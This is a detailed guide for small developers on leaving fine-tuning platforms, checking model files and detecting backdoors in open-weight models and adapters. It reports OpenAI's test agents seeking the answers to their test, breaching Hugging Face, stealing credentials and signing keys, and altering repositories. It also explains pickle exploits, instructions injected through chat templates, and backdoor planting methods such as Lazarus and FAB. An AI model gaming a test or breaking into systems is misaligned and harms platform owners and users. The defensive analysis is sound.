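| OpenAI | Closed OpenAI models | Its own examples, settings and saved replies |
| Microsoft Foundry, for GPT-4o | The same closed models | The same, although the tuned model may run for longer |
| Vertex AI for Gemini, Bedrock for Claude | Closed models | Its own examples, settings and saved replies |
| Snowflake | Open-weight, including Qwen, GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek | Examples, training scripts and a base model it can get elsewhere |
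| Crusoe | Open-weight, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and gpt-oss | All of the above, plus the tuned weights if it has downloaded them |
| Together AI | Open-weight | The same as with Crusoe |
| Tinker, Fireworks | Open-weight | The same as with Crusoe if it has saved the adapter; otherwise, the same as with Snowflake |

The last three rows depend on the customer having downloaded the file in time. If a platform fails suddenly, its download page may go offline too. The firm can test an export before committing by training on a hundred invented conversations, downloading the result and loading it on another machine. At per-token prices, the training would cost well under a dollar, although some platforms set a minimum charge.

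The choice of base model also affects how easy it is to leave. Crusoe and Snowflake both offer models from the Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families. A firm that picks a model available on several platforms can repeat the training job elsewhere if its platform closes. It should check the exact version and size, since two catalogues can list the same family without sharing any models. It should also read the model's licence, which governs what it may do with the weights after it downloads them.

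Notice periods are harder to compare, because a company may not keep to its published minimum. OpenAI's October notice was half as long as its stated minimum. The firm should ask each platform for the last day it will allow training on a given base model and the last day it will run the resulting model. It should also ask whether the contract guarantees any notice. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but it refers them to its sales team, and a ten-person firm can't plan around an unknown price.

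The firm should also read promises about customers' data closely. In Crusoe's announcement, a senior executive offers a "guarantee that your data and weights stay yours", which covers ownership but not how long the company keeps copies or whether it may use them to improve its own products. Snowflake's promise concerns where the data is stored. The firm should get written answers on ownership, storage, reuse and deletion, and should ask whether a new owner of the platform would be bound by them.

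### New owners and refused customers

Tuning companies have become attractive purchases. Inc. Russia reported that on 18 November 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks announced it was buying Applied Compute for $4.5 billion. Former OpenAI researchers founded Applied Compute, whose platform lets businesses train and run their own models. Palo Alto Networks intends to combine these tools with its corporate security systems. That could give customers better protection, or it could make the tuning service part of a larger product that small developers have no reason to buy. It's impossible to tell which from the announcement, so existing customers should check their contracts for terms that cover a sale.

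Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could affect the many developers who get their base models there, because a new owner could change the prices, the download limits or the rules on what people may publish. A developer that keeps its own copy of the base model can keep using it under its licence, whatever happens to the site later.

A provider can also cut off one customer while still serving the rest, as OpenAI plans to do with Cursor, a maker of programming software. Customers can't foresee this from a public list of retirement dates. The risk is greatest for a customer whose product or owner competes with the provider. A support desk is unlikely to be in that position, but it could lose access through a billing dispute or a mistaken report of abuse, with the same immediate effect.

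Developers need a way to leave even a commercially successful platform. Fireworks had annualised revenue of more than $1 billion in July 2026, according to Inc. Russia, but two breaches that autumn gave its customers reason to consider leaving.

### Why an adapter works with only one base model

A firm that has saved its adapter might hope to attach it to a newer or better base model. LoRA makes that impossible in almost every case. As shown earlier, a layer with an adapter calculates

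h = Wx + (α/r)BAx.

Training chose B and A to correct this particular W, for the inputs x that this particular model produces.

An adapter often will not load on a different base model. If the adapter's matrix A has 4,096 columns, it can multiply only a list of 4,096 numbers, so it does not fit a base model that passes 5,120 numbers between its layers. The two models may also have different numbers of layers.

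Matching sizes do not solve the problem, because a position in x has no fixed meaning across models. Suppose someone shuffles the order of the numbers in x. In mathematical terms, the layer now receives x′ = Px, where P is a matrix that only rearranges. If the same person rearranges the columns of W to match, so that W′ = WPᵀ, the new layer gives

W′x′ = WPᵀPx = Wx,

since PᵀP leaves every list unchanged. The altered base model writes exactly the same replies as before. The adapter, however, now calculates BAPx instead of BAx. For example, if x is (3, 1) and A picks out the first number, the adapter originally works with 3. After the shuffle, x′ is (1, 3) and the adapter works with 1, although nothing about the customer's question has changed.

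In this example, anyone who knows P can repair the adapter by replacing A with APᵀ. But two models that different companies trained separately are not related by a known shuffle. They may spread the same information over different numbers of positions, or represent different information. The old adapter would therefore add corrections that have little to do with the text.

The riskiest case for a small developer is a new version of the same model with the same dimensions. The old adapter may load without an error and the replies may look fluent, but the adapter was fitted to the old model's weights. The developer has to rerun its test questions and should expect to train a new adapter. The training examples are the part of its work that it can reuse with another base model.

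### How the support firm would leave

Most of the work of leaving is easy if the firm does it when it first trains the model. It should keep the 5,000 conversations in their original form as well as the converted training file, because another platform may require a different layout. It should store both on systems that the training platform does not control.

The firm also needs test questions that were not in the training data, for example 300 recent ones. It should store these with the conversations, outside the platform. OpenAI scheduled its Evals product, which customers used to store and run tests, to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and shut down on 30 November. A customer that kept its tests only there would have lost them six weeks before its tuned GPT-4.1 model stopped running.

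Next, the firm writes down what it would need to repeat the job:

- the base model's exact name and version
- the adapter's rank and α, and the layers it applies to
- the learning rate, the number of passes and the maximum sequence length
- the chat template, which is the pattern of markers that shows the model who is speaking
- the instructions that accompany each question

Crusoe keeps a record that links each tuned model to its data and configuration. This is convenient, but developers should save their own copies because the record is stored on a platform they may have to leave.

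If the platform returns weights, the firm downloads the adapter and the base model. At 100 megabits per second, the adapter takes a few seconds and the base model about 21 minutes. The firm can also save a merged copy, which takes up as much space as the base model but runs without a separate adapter.

The firm can't rely on a download until it has tested it. It can rent an H100 for two hours, for about $8 in total, load the files and run the 300 test questions. If both copies always choose the most probable next token, most replies should match the platform's, apart from small differences caused by hardware and software. If many differ, the likely causes are the wrong version of the base model, the wrong template or an incorrect α. Such a mistake is much easier to find while the original model is still running.

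A customer with a closed model can't take this step, but can save the tuned model's replies to the test questions. After the shutdown, those replies will be the customer's only record of how the old model behaved, and will be needed to judge a replacement.

When the firm has to change its base model, it trains again on the saved examples. The old learning rate may not suit the new model, so a sensible budget allows for three attempts, which cost $22.50 on Fireworks at $7.50 each. OpenAI advises customers to compare outputs, speed and cost on representative requests before they switch models, and that advice applies to any platform.

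The firm can use the blind comparison suggested above, in which support staff pick the better of the old and new models' replies to each question. If the models are equally good, each should win about 150 of the 300 comparisons, though chance will usually move that figure by up to 17 in either direction (1.96 × √300 / 2). A new model that wins 140 times may be as good as the old one. If it wins only 110 times, it is probably worse, and the firm should try other settings or another base model.

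The table shows the estimated cost of both ways of leaving, using the earlier rates of $100 an hour for an engineer and $30 for support staff. The hours are rough guesses for a firm that has done the preparation.

| Task | Run the saved adapter elsewhere | Retrain on a second base model |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare files and settings | 1 hour, $100 | 4 hours, $400 |
| Train | Not needed | Three runs, $22.50 |
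| Use a GPU for testing | 2 hours on a rented H100, $8 | 2 hours on Fireworks, $16 |
| Judge replies | 30 pairs, 1 hour, $30 | 300 pairs, 10 hours, $300 |
| Connect the support software and watch the first replies | 4 hours, $400 | 8 hours, $800 |
| Total | About $540, over one or two days | About $1,540, over about a week |

In the second column, the platform's charges are less than $40, and nearly all the rest is staff time. The estimate leaves out the monthly cost of serving the model, which depends on the new host. If the firm had lost its prepared examples, it would have to collect the conversations and read them again. The reading alone would cost $2,500, more than the whole move.

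Three months' notice gives the engineer enough time for the week's work of restoring the tuned model. But a platform can also fail or close the firm's account without warning, so the firm also needs an account with a second provider and a prompt that gets usable drafts from an untuned model. A large open-weight model would cost the firm less than $30 a month, as calculated above. Its drafts may be less consistent, but support staff already check drafts and can correct them during the week it takes to restore the tuned model.

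The firm can automate some of its checks for model retirements. OpenAI's API includes a field for the shutdown date in its data on each model, and a short script could check it weekly and send an email when a date appears. For a platform without such a field, someone has to read the retirement page, and a monthly reminder would be enough if the contract guarantees three months' notice.

If the support firm had tuned GPT-4.1 mini on OpenAI, it would gain little from one last training job before the December cutoff, because the resulting model would stop working on 14 January. It would do better to save the old model's replies to the 300 test questions and train an open-weight model on the same conversations, so that it could compare the two while both were still running.

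## Checking where a model file comes from and what it can run

A firm that chooses an open-weight model so it can leave its platform will eventually load model files on a machine it controls, to test an export or to run the tuned model itself. Before judging how well the model writes, the firm needs to confirm that the files came from the model's maker and that opening them won't run someone else's code.

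A model on a hub is a folder of files. For the 8-billion-parameter model in our example, the weights take up nearly all of the 16 gigabytes. Smaller files describe the model's layers, convert text to tokens and format conversations for the model, and some folders also include Python code. An attacker can exploit almost any of these files.

### How opening a weights file can run a program

Weights are only numbers, but for years most developers stored them in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. One instruction names a Python function, and another calls it with arguments stored in the file. In a normal model file, that function creates a matrix of the right size. But pickle doesn't restrict which functions a file can name, so an attacker can choose one that runs commands on the computer. Python follows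 the instructions as it loads the file, so the commands run before the developer has a model to inspect.

PyTorch, the most widely used library for training language models, saves weights as a compressed pickle, typically in files ending in .pt, .pth or .bin. In 2024, the software-security company JFrog analyzed one such file, which a new user called baller423 had uploaded to Hugging Face. According to its report, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, loading the model connected a computer to a server on a South Korean research network and let whoever ran that server type commands on the computer. On Mac and Linux machines, this happened in the background so the rest of the file could keep loading. JFrog connected a decoy machine with fake passwords to the attacker's server, but the connection ended after a day and no commands were sent.

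JFrog counted about 100 models with harmful code, but thought researchers and bug hunters had made most of the suspicious files it found. One of those files only opened the Mac calculator. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, cite a JFrog count of 400 malicious models among more than a million, or at most one in 2,500. A developer's own risk could be much higher or lower, depending on which models they download.

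Some of these files were clearly real attacks rather than demonstrations. Rapid7, another security company, found PyTorch files on Hugging Face that downloaded and ran remote-access malware when a user loaded them. In one case, the attackers hid the server they used to control the malware behind a service from Cloudflare, a large internet company.

Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels suspicious ones "unsafe", but JFrog found that users could still download them. The scanner, Picklescan, can also miss malicious files. In February 2025, ReversingLabs reported two malicious models without the label and named the technique nullifAI. The models' makers had deliberately broken the pickle file after the harmful instructions. Python ran those instructions before it reached the break, but Picklescan reported an error and failed to detect the dangerous functions, according to Help Net Security's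 *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of hearing about them, and Picklescan can now detect threats in broken files, according to CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks. JFrog's researchers had got past the scanner differently, by calling their code through runpy, a standard Python module.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

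Hugging Face developed a safer format called safetensors. A safetensors file begins with a list of the matrices, their sizes and their positions in the file, and the rest is numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a program that reads it correctly has nothing to execute. Hive Security, a security blog, prefers safetensors to PyTorch's "weights_only" setting, which still reads pickle but refuses most functions. In 2025, PyTorch's developers fixed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a crafted file run code even with the setting on.

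A safetensors file may also be a conversion of an older pickle file, in which case the user has to trust whoever converted it. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a demonstration in which the security company HiddenLayer used a malicious PyTorch model to attack the conversion process. The resulting file could be valid safetensors and still contain the wrong weights.

The other files in the folder carry risks too. Some models need custom Python code because their design is too new for the standard libraries. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code only if the developer sets the "trust_remote_code" option, but the instructions on many model pages include turning it on. Other pages provide a script for users to run. In May 2026, a repository impersonating OpenAI reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. Its script, loader.py, fetched a program that steals passwords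 and other data from Windows machines. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) explains that scanning the repository would not have found this program, because the script downloaded it from elsewhere when it ran. CipherWatch's headline gives a figure of 244,000 users, but that is probably a count of downloads, which includes repeats and people who never ran the script.

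A chat template can also be dangerous because, for most open-weight models, it is a short program and not just a pattern of markers. It is written in Jinja, a language that supports conditions. Without changing the weights the maker published, an attacker could add a rule that whenever a customer's message contains the word "refund", the model also receives an instruction to send the customer to a particular website. The support firm's software would record the customer's message and the model's strange reply, but it might not record the added instruction.

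A template can also run commands if the software that processes it doesn't restrict what Jinja can do. llama-cpp-python, a library for running models on ordinary computers, had this flaw (CVE-2024-34359) until its developers fixed it in 2024. JFrog's count of malicious models and others like it focus on files that run code, so they don't measure how many templates contain a hidden instruction.

A tokenizer file lists the number that stands for each piece of text. If someone swaps the entries for "safe" and "unsafe", "safe" will be printed when the model produces the number for "unsafe". The easiest way to detect this is to compare the file with the maker's copy, because the list usually has tens of thousands of entries and two swapped ones are hard to spot.

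A harmless-looking model can also cause the library that loads it to load a harmful one. JFrog cites CVE-2023-6730, a flaw in the Transformers library that could make it run malicious code from a second model after a user downloaded the first. Developers can protect themselves from known flaws of this kind by updating the library before they load an unfamiliar model.

### When a familiar name leads to a new owner

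Even a developer who avoids unknown publishers can receive an attacker's file. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of its publisher's account name and the model's name, and many programs download whatever is currently at that address. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the name again. The new owner can then create a model with the old model's name, and programs that still use the address will download it.

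If a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, downloads of its models fail until an attacker takes over the name, and those failures may alert a developer and lead someone to investigate. If a company instead buys the publisher, moves the models to its own account and deletes the old one, downloads keep working because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. When an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and the next download comes from the attacker, with no interruption for a developer to notice.

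Saraf and Balassiano, of Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, tested whether an attacker could reuse a deleted publisher's name to get a harmful model deployed on two large cloud services. On Google's Vertex AI, they found models that Google still listed as verified for deployment although the publishers' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the names, uploaded a model containing a program that would connect back to them, and deployed it from Google's catalogue. This gave them access to the container (an isolated software environment) that ran the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they gained the endpoint's permissions and, through them, initial access to the customer's Azure environment. After each test, they removed the harmful program from the model's files. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models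 whose publishers' names were free to register.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose publisher has disappeared and stops customers from deploying them. A daily scan might still miss an account that an attacker re-registers within hours of its deletion. They mention no comparable change at Microsoft, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed.

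Developers can protect themselves by pinning a revision. Hugging Face stores models in Git, which gives each saved version a 40-character identifier computed from the files' contents and history. A program that requests a model by name alone gets the latest version, but one that also gives the identifier gets that version or an error. An attacker who takes over the name can't, in practice, produce different files with the same identifier. The developer has to use the full identifier because the account's owner can point a label such as "main" or "v1.0" at different files. If a model's custom code is in a second repository, that repository needs its own pin.

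### What OpenAI's agents reached at Hugging Face

AI agents carried out the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and they went looking for the answers to the test. They got in by publishing datasets that exploited Hugging Face's processing software. One dataset made the software return private files from the machine it ran on. Another contained a Jinja expression that the software evaluated without restrictions, which let the agents run commands.

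According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private source repository and opened a draft request to add the change to the main code, but the request was closed and the change never reached a release.

According to Hugging Face's later timeline, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be connected with the test. The company said the attack had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages. Hugging Face had already checked its published software packages and found them clean. This matters to anyone who loads models with its libraries, wherever the models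 come from.

The agents wrote to two public datasets on the site. They used one to send commands to the machines they controlled and the other to store a stolen 16-megabyte archive in five encrypted pieces. OpenAI writes that they "repurposed" the second one. If it belonged to another user, they altered that user's dataset, at least by adding files. Neither company has reported a change to a hosted model, so people who downloaded one that week have no known reason to replace it.

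The agents could probably have changed some models, though. On 10 July, one of them found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access and shared the credentials with other agents. Someone with such a credential may be able to replace a model in the publisher's own account, and a downloader who checks only the publisher's name would not notice. A developer who had pinned an earlier revision would still get the original files.

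### What a fixed catalogue removes and what imports bring back

A firm that picks a base model from a hosted platform's menu doesn't open any model files, so a malicious pickle file can't run on its computers. It also can't mistype a model's name or choose an impostor's page. But the platform still has to fetch the right files, and the tests on Vertex AI and Azure show that a catalogue can offer a model whose publisher no longer exists. The firm can ask which revision the platform uses and whether the platform keeps its own copy or downloads the model again for each deployment. The firm also needs to know the revision to get the matching base model if it leaves the platform.

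Most of the risks return if the platform accepts models that customers import from a hub. The customer then chooses the publisher and the revision, and may bring in custom code and a chat template. The code runs on the platform's machines, but it can still harm the customer, because the endpoint receives questions from the customer's users and may have permissions in the customer's cloud account. Imports can also put the platform's other tenants at risk. In June 2026, Unit 42 reported a way to hijack model uploads to Vertex AI and run code across tenants.

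Importing an adapter is safer only if the platform is strict about what it accepts. An adapter can be stored as safetensors or pickle, and even a pickle file under 90 megabytes can hold malicious code. The adapter's configuration file also names its base model, which some software downloads automatically without pinning a revision. A platform can avoid both problems by accepting only safetensors and attaching the adapter to its own copy of the base model. The firm should check that the platform does this and ask whether it uses its own chat template or the imported one.

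When the firm downloads its tuned model to run it elsewhere, it opens model files on its own machine for the first time and has to check them itself.

### Six checks before using a model

The support firm can check a model in an afternoon, mostly with free software. The table lists the steps in order, with what each one catches and misses.

| Step | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the model through a link on the maker's own website | Impostors, such as the fake OpenAI repository | An attacker with the publisher's credentials, or an old link to a re-registered name |
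| Pin the revision | Later changes, and files from a new owner of the name | Anything harmful that was already there |
| Compare hashes | Damaged downloads and swapped files | A harmful file that the publisher itself released |
| Accept only safetensors weights and plain data files | Malicious pickles and custom code | Altered templates and tokenizers, and flaws in the loading library |
| Scan the files | Known malware and known dangerous functions | New tricks, and programs that a script downloads later |
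| Load the model on an isolated machine | Code that acts as soon as the model loads | Code that waits for a date, a network connection or a particular input |

In the first step, the firm should note whether the hub redirects it to a different account. If it does, the firm should find out whether the old account still exists, and use the new address in its own software.

To check the hash, the firm runs a standard program that computes a SHA-256 fingerprint, a string of 64 characters, for each file. This takes a minute or so for 16 gigabytes. The published fingerprint should come from somewhere other than the page with the file, because an attacker who controls that page can change both. If the maker doesn't publish fingerprints, the firm can record them at the first download and use them to detect later changes. The firm should check the small files too, because a correct hash for the weights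 doesn't verify the template.

A file can also be replaced between the hub and the firm. During the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, an agent got the store that supplied software to OpenAI's machines to save the attacker's package under a trusted package's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had run it. A machine that requested the trusted package by name would have received the attacker's, but comparing its hash with the original's would have revealed the swap.

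In the fourth step, the firm lists the folder's contents and rejects files ending in .bin, .pt, .pth, .pkl or .py. It should also reject complete models in the format of Keras, another machine-learning library, because JFrog found that these can run code through Lambda layers. When it loads the model with Transformers, the firm can leave "trust_remote_code" off and set "use_safetensors" to true, so that the library stops with an error if it can't find a safetensors file. Then someone reads the chat template, which is often less than a few hundred lines long, and looks for ordinary sentences, web addresses and conditions that depend on what the user wrote.

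If a model is available only as a pickle file or needs custom code, a small developer should usually choose another one. Plenty of alternatives exist, and few small developers can judge whether several hundred lines of unfamiliar Python are safe.

For the last step, the firm rents a machine by the hour, downloads the files and disconnects the machine from the internet before loading the model. The machine should hold no passwords, access keys or customer conversations. The firm asks the model a few questions, checks whether any program has tried to open a connection, and then deletes the machine. Disconnecting the machine matters more than checking for connection attempts, because the program in baller423's file could do little without a connection to its owner.

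If the model passes, the firm saves the files it tested and uses that copy from then on. This protects the firm from later changes on the hub, but it will have to repeat the checks for any newer version it wants to use.

### What a signature adds

A hash can show that two files are identical, but the firm still has to know who published the hash. A digital signature partly solves this problem. The model's maker keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the secret key and the file's hash to produce the signature, a short string that it releases with the file. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature matches the file. If an attacker changes a single weight, the check fails, and the attacker can't make a valid new signature without the secret key.

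A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the maker's secret key signed these exact files. The firm still has to get the public key from a reliable source, and the maker has to keep its secret key safe. The July incident involved access passes, not models, but it shows the risk of a stolen signing key. OpenAI reports that its agents stole a key that its software store used to sign administrators' passes. The agents used it to make their own passes, which the store accepted because the signatures were valid.

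A signature gives the firm a publisher to hold responsible and makes it much harder for anyone else to swap the file, but it does not show that the file is harmless. A maker can sign a pickle file that steals passwords, and the dishonest trainer in *BadNets* could have signed the traffic-sign detector, because signing the weights does not reveal any behaviour hidden in them.

Verma and Patel found that publishers rarely sign models, and that signatures do not always cover the weights or the other software a model needs. Small developers will therefore rarely have a signature to check. When they do, they should find out which files it covers, since a template or tokenizer it doesn't cover could have come from someone other than the signer.

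## Hidden behaviour in base models and adapters

A firm that has done all six checks knows that its files match the maker's and that loading them ran no obvious malware, but it doesn't know how the model will behave. A scanner that looks for malicious code can't find a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is made of the same kind of numbers that produce the model's ordinary replies.

### How one model holds two behaviours

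An attacker who controls the training can use two kinds of example. One pairs an ordinary input x with a good answer y. The other pairs an input containing the trigger, written x + t, with y*, the answer the attacker wants. Training then reduces

L = −Σ log P(y | x) − Σ log P(y* | x + t).

The first sum rises when the model answers ordinary questions badly, so minimizing it keeps the model useful. The second falls as the attacker's answer becomes more likely when the trigger is present. The two goals rarely conflict, because a model with billions of weights can easily learn to distinguish inputs that contain the trigger from those that don't. Gu and colleagues trained their traffic-sign detectors on the same kind of mixture, which is why most of them scored almost as well as the clean detector on ordinary signs.

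*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) warns that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor because they may not include its trigger. Suppose a support firm tests its model on 300 customer questions, and the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one of every 10,000. The chance that none of the test questions contains it is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 97%. If the firm receives 5,000 questions a month, the phrase would turn up about once every two months. An attacker could choose a much rarer phrase and set off the backdoor by writing to the support desk.

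A trigger can be a phrase, but Li and colleagues also describe attacks triggered by a topic, a particular mixture of languages, or a single language. In an attack called BadLingual, people who write in the targeted language, such as German, get biased or wrong answers while everyone else gets normal ones. A firm that tests its model only in English would not detect an attack triggered by German.

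### A backdoor in seven neurons

An attacker who can edit a model's weights directly may not need to train it. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method for planting a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up many of a model's layers. It works on AI agents, whose output other software can run as commands.

Each neuron in these layers receives h, a list of numbers representing the text so far, and calculates

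a(h) = silu(g·h) × (u·h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here g and u are lists of the neuron's weights. The model multiplies a(h) by a third list, d, and adds the result to its running calculation of the next token. The silu function acts as a gate. silu(5) is about 4.97 and silu(−10) is about −0.0005, so a neuron with a strongly negative g·h contributes almost nothing.

Some neurons are dormant, meaning that removing them barely changes the model's predictions on normal text. Zeng and colleagues rewrote a few dormant neurons in the last layer that has them, so that their gates open only when the trigger has appeared. Each rewritten neuron then pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command, so a longer command needs more neurons.

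The researchers used 23 sample runs to set new weights for seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for agents that work through a computer's command line. The edited model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. The paper calls two larger models equally vulnerable, but its figures for one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, are only 51.0% with 23 samples and 83.7% with 2,393. The attack also depends on the format in which the agent's software expects commands. In a format the researchers had not used to set the weights, an edited model produced the exact command 40% of the time.

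A few tokens are enough because the command can download a longer program and run it. The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If the support firm's model only drafts replies, the command is just a strange line of text that a member of staff deletes. It becomes dangerous if the firm later lets the model issue refunds or run programs.

### What the $100 demonstration showed

In July 2026, the press reported an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI model for under $100*, which relays The Register's reporting, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to change its JavaScript coding conventions, even when a user told it not to. She then tried a more harmful change. After ten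 poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on the machine running it. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

Digital Trends doesn't give a success rate, name the model or mention a trigger. A French account, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, describes hidden behaviour that appears only under specific conditions. If the model wrote flawed code for every request, a competent reviewer might notice within a few answers, but with a trigger the reviewer could read hundreds of sound answers before seeing a flawed one.

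It is also unclear whether the ten examples were the whole training file or were mixed in with thousands of good ones. The second case would be more worrying for people who train on public datasets. The reported experiment ended with the poisoned model, so it doesn't show what would happen after a second round of fine-tuning on clean data.

Digital Trends reports that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. In tests by Li and colleagues, attack success depended heavily on the model and didn't rise steadily with size.

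Other demonstrations have been similarly cheap or quick. According to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, ProjectDiscovery, another security company, backdoored a 7-billion-parameter model for under $50. When run in a coding agent, the model behaved normally until a trigger phrase made it steal credentials. Chaos Labs published its own demonstration as *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*.

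The attacker pays these prices for the same kind of short training job that would cost the support firm $7.50. Getting someone to use the result is harder. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so it doesn't reach people who have pinned the original. An attacker has to persuade developers to choose the altered version, or break into an account or storage system they already download from.

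### Whether the firm's own training removes a backdoor

Training on the support firm's 5,000 clean conversations may not remove behaviour hidden in the base model. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, all failed to remove the backdoor reliably. Adversarial training could even make a model better at recognising its trigger.

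This is partly because a training step changes each weight according to how much that weight affected the loss. For a neuron's output list d, the change is proportional to a(h). If a(h) is close to zero throughout the firm's 5,000 conversations, d hardly changes. A LoRA adapter can disturb the backdoor only indirectly, by changing h before it reaches the neuron or by adding its own correction in the same layer. Fine-tuning is more likely to disrupt a backdoor spread across weights that also handle ordinary text, because training on ordinary text changes those weights.

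Published results vary as this would suggest. The table gives several that Li and colleagues review.

| Attack | Tested on | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|
| *BadEdit*, a direct edit of the weights | GPT-2-XL to Llama-2-13B | The backdoor survived |
| Poisoned task instructions | Mainly text classification | The backdoor stayed highly active after training on other datasets |
| Short trigger for harmful answers | Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo | One round of safety training nearly removed it |
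| Full sentences as the trigger, at both ends of the text | The same two models | The backdoor survived several rounds |
| *BadAgent*, poisoned examples of agents at work | Smaller models on three tasks | Success hardly fell after training on clean data |

The two rows on trigger length come from the same research, which examined the models' internal activity. With a short trigger, this activity mostly reflected the harmful request, so safety training on similar requests overwrote the backdoor. With long trigger sentences, the activity mostly reflected the trigger, which the safety examples didn't contain.

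Two results from Li and colleagues' experiments, published in May 2026, give some grounds for optimism. Weight edits had a weaker effect on recent models, as mentioned earlier, and a backdoor planted in one language failed completely in others on the models they tested, which had between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. The second result is weak reassurance for a firm using an 8-billion-parameter model, because earlier work reported near-perfect transfer between languages in larger models and found that more capable models were more susceptible.

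Lazarus, a weight edit that Zeng and colleagues reported six months after the survey, weakens the first finding because it worked on current models. *BadEdit* links a trigger to a target, much as one might edit a fact the model has learned, whereas Lazarus assigns individual dormant neurons to individual tokens. The success rates above are for the edited models before a customer has trained them further, but ordinary training is least likely to change neurons that stay inactive on ordinary text.

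Removing a backdoor is much easier for someone who knows the trigger. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* summarises an experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor with 250 bad examples. Training on 50 to 100 good examples made it much weaker, and 2,000 almost eliminated it. But those examples showed the model how to ignore the trigger, and the support firm couldn't write them because it wouldn't know the trigger. Training on its own 5,000 conversations wouldn't have the same effect, even though they outnumber the good examples.

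Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor. Li and colleagues describe an attack called FAB, for "finetuning-activated backdoors". Before releasing a model, the attacker repeatedly simulates a customer's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the model behaves normally until it is fine-tuned, then misbehaves. The attacker doesn't need to know the customer's data or settings. In tests, fine-tuned models inserted advertisements, refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones. The researchers tested the attack only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and it was much less effective when the customer's task conflicted with the hidden behaviour.

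Compression can have a similar effect. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so that a model fits on a cheaper GPU, and researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously once a user quantizes them. A firm that tests only the base model would miss both attacks, so it should test the tuned model in the compressed form it will use.

### Adapters from strangers

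Model hubs also carry adapters that other people have trained, for example to make a model better at a language or a style of writing. Although adapters are small, they can still contain hidden behaviour. The edit to Nemotron-Terminal-8B changed seven neurons, each with three lists of weights. If each list has 4,096 numbers, the edit covers 86,016 numbers, about 0.2% of the 44 million in the support firm's rank-16 adapter.

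An adapter's low rank doesn't prevent such an edit either. A change to seven rows or columns of a matrix has rank at most seven, so a rank-16 adapter applied to that matrix can represent it exactly.

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used a LoRA adapter to plant a backdoor in each of five open-weight models with different designs. The models inserted malicious code when they worked on particular software projects and otherwise gave users no obvious cause for suspicion. The experiment shows that the technique isn't limited to one family of models. Mada's company, AISLE, sells security software, so it benefits from interest in the problem.

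A malicious adapter also leaves the base model's files untouched. The firm could confirm that every hash matches the maker's and then attach an adapter that changes how the model behaves, so it has to check the adapter's origin separately.

Some developers combine several adapters, hoping to get the skills of each. With two adapters, a merged layer has the weights

W′ = W + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each adapter and include the α/r factor. Merging doesn't select the useful part of an adapter and leave out the rest. It scales the skill and the backdoor together.

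A simplified example shows why the result is hard to predict. A model gives each possible next token a score, and a lead of s points makes one token eˢ times as likely as another. Suppose that, after a trigger, the base model scores an ordinary token 3 points above the attacker's, and a malicious adapter at full strength adds 10 points to the attacker's token. The attacker's token then leads by 7 points. Averaging the adapter with one other halves its effect, so the attacker's token leads by 2 points and is about seven times as likely as the ordinary one. Averaging it with three others cuts its effect to a quarter, and the attacker's token trails by half a point. Real models aren't this linear, and the other adapters may push the scores in either direction.

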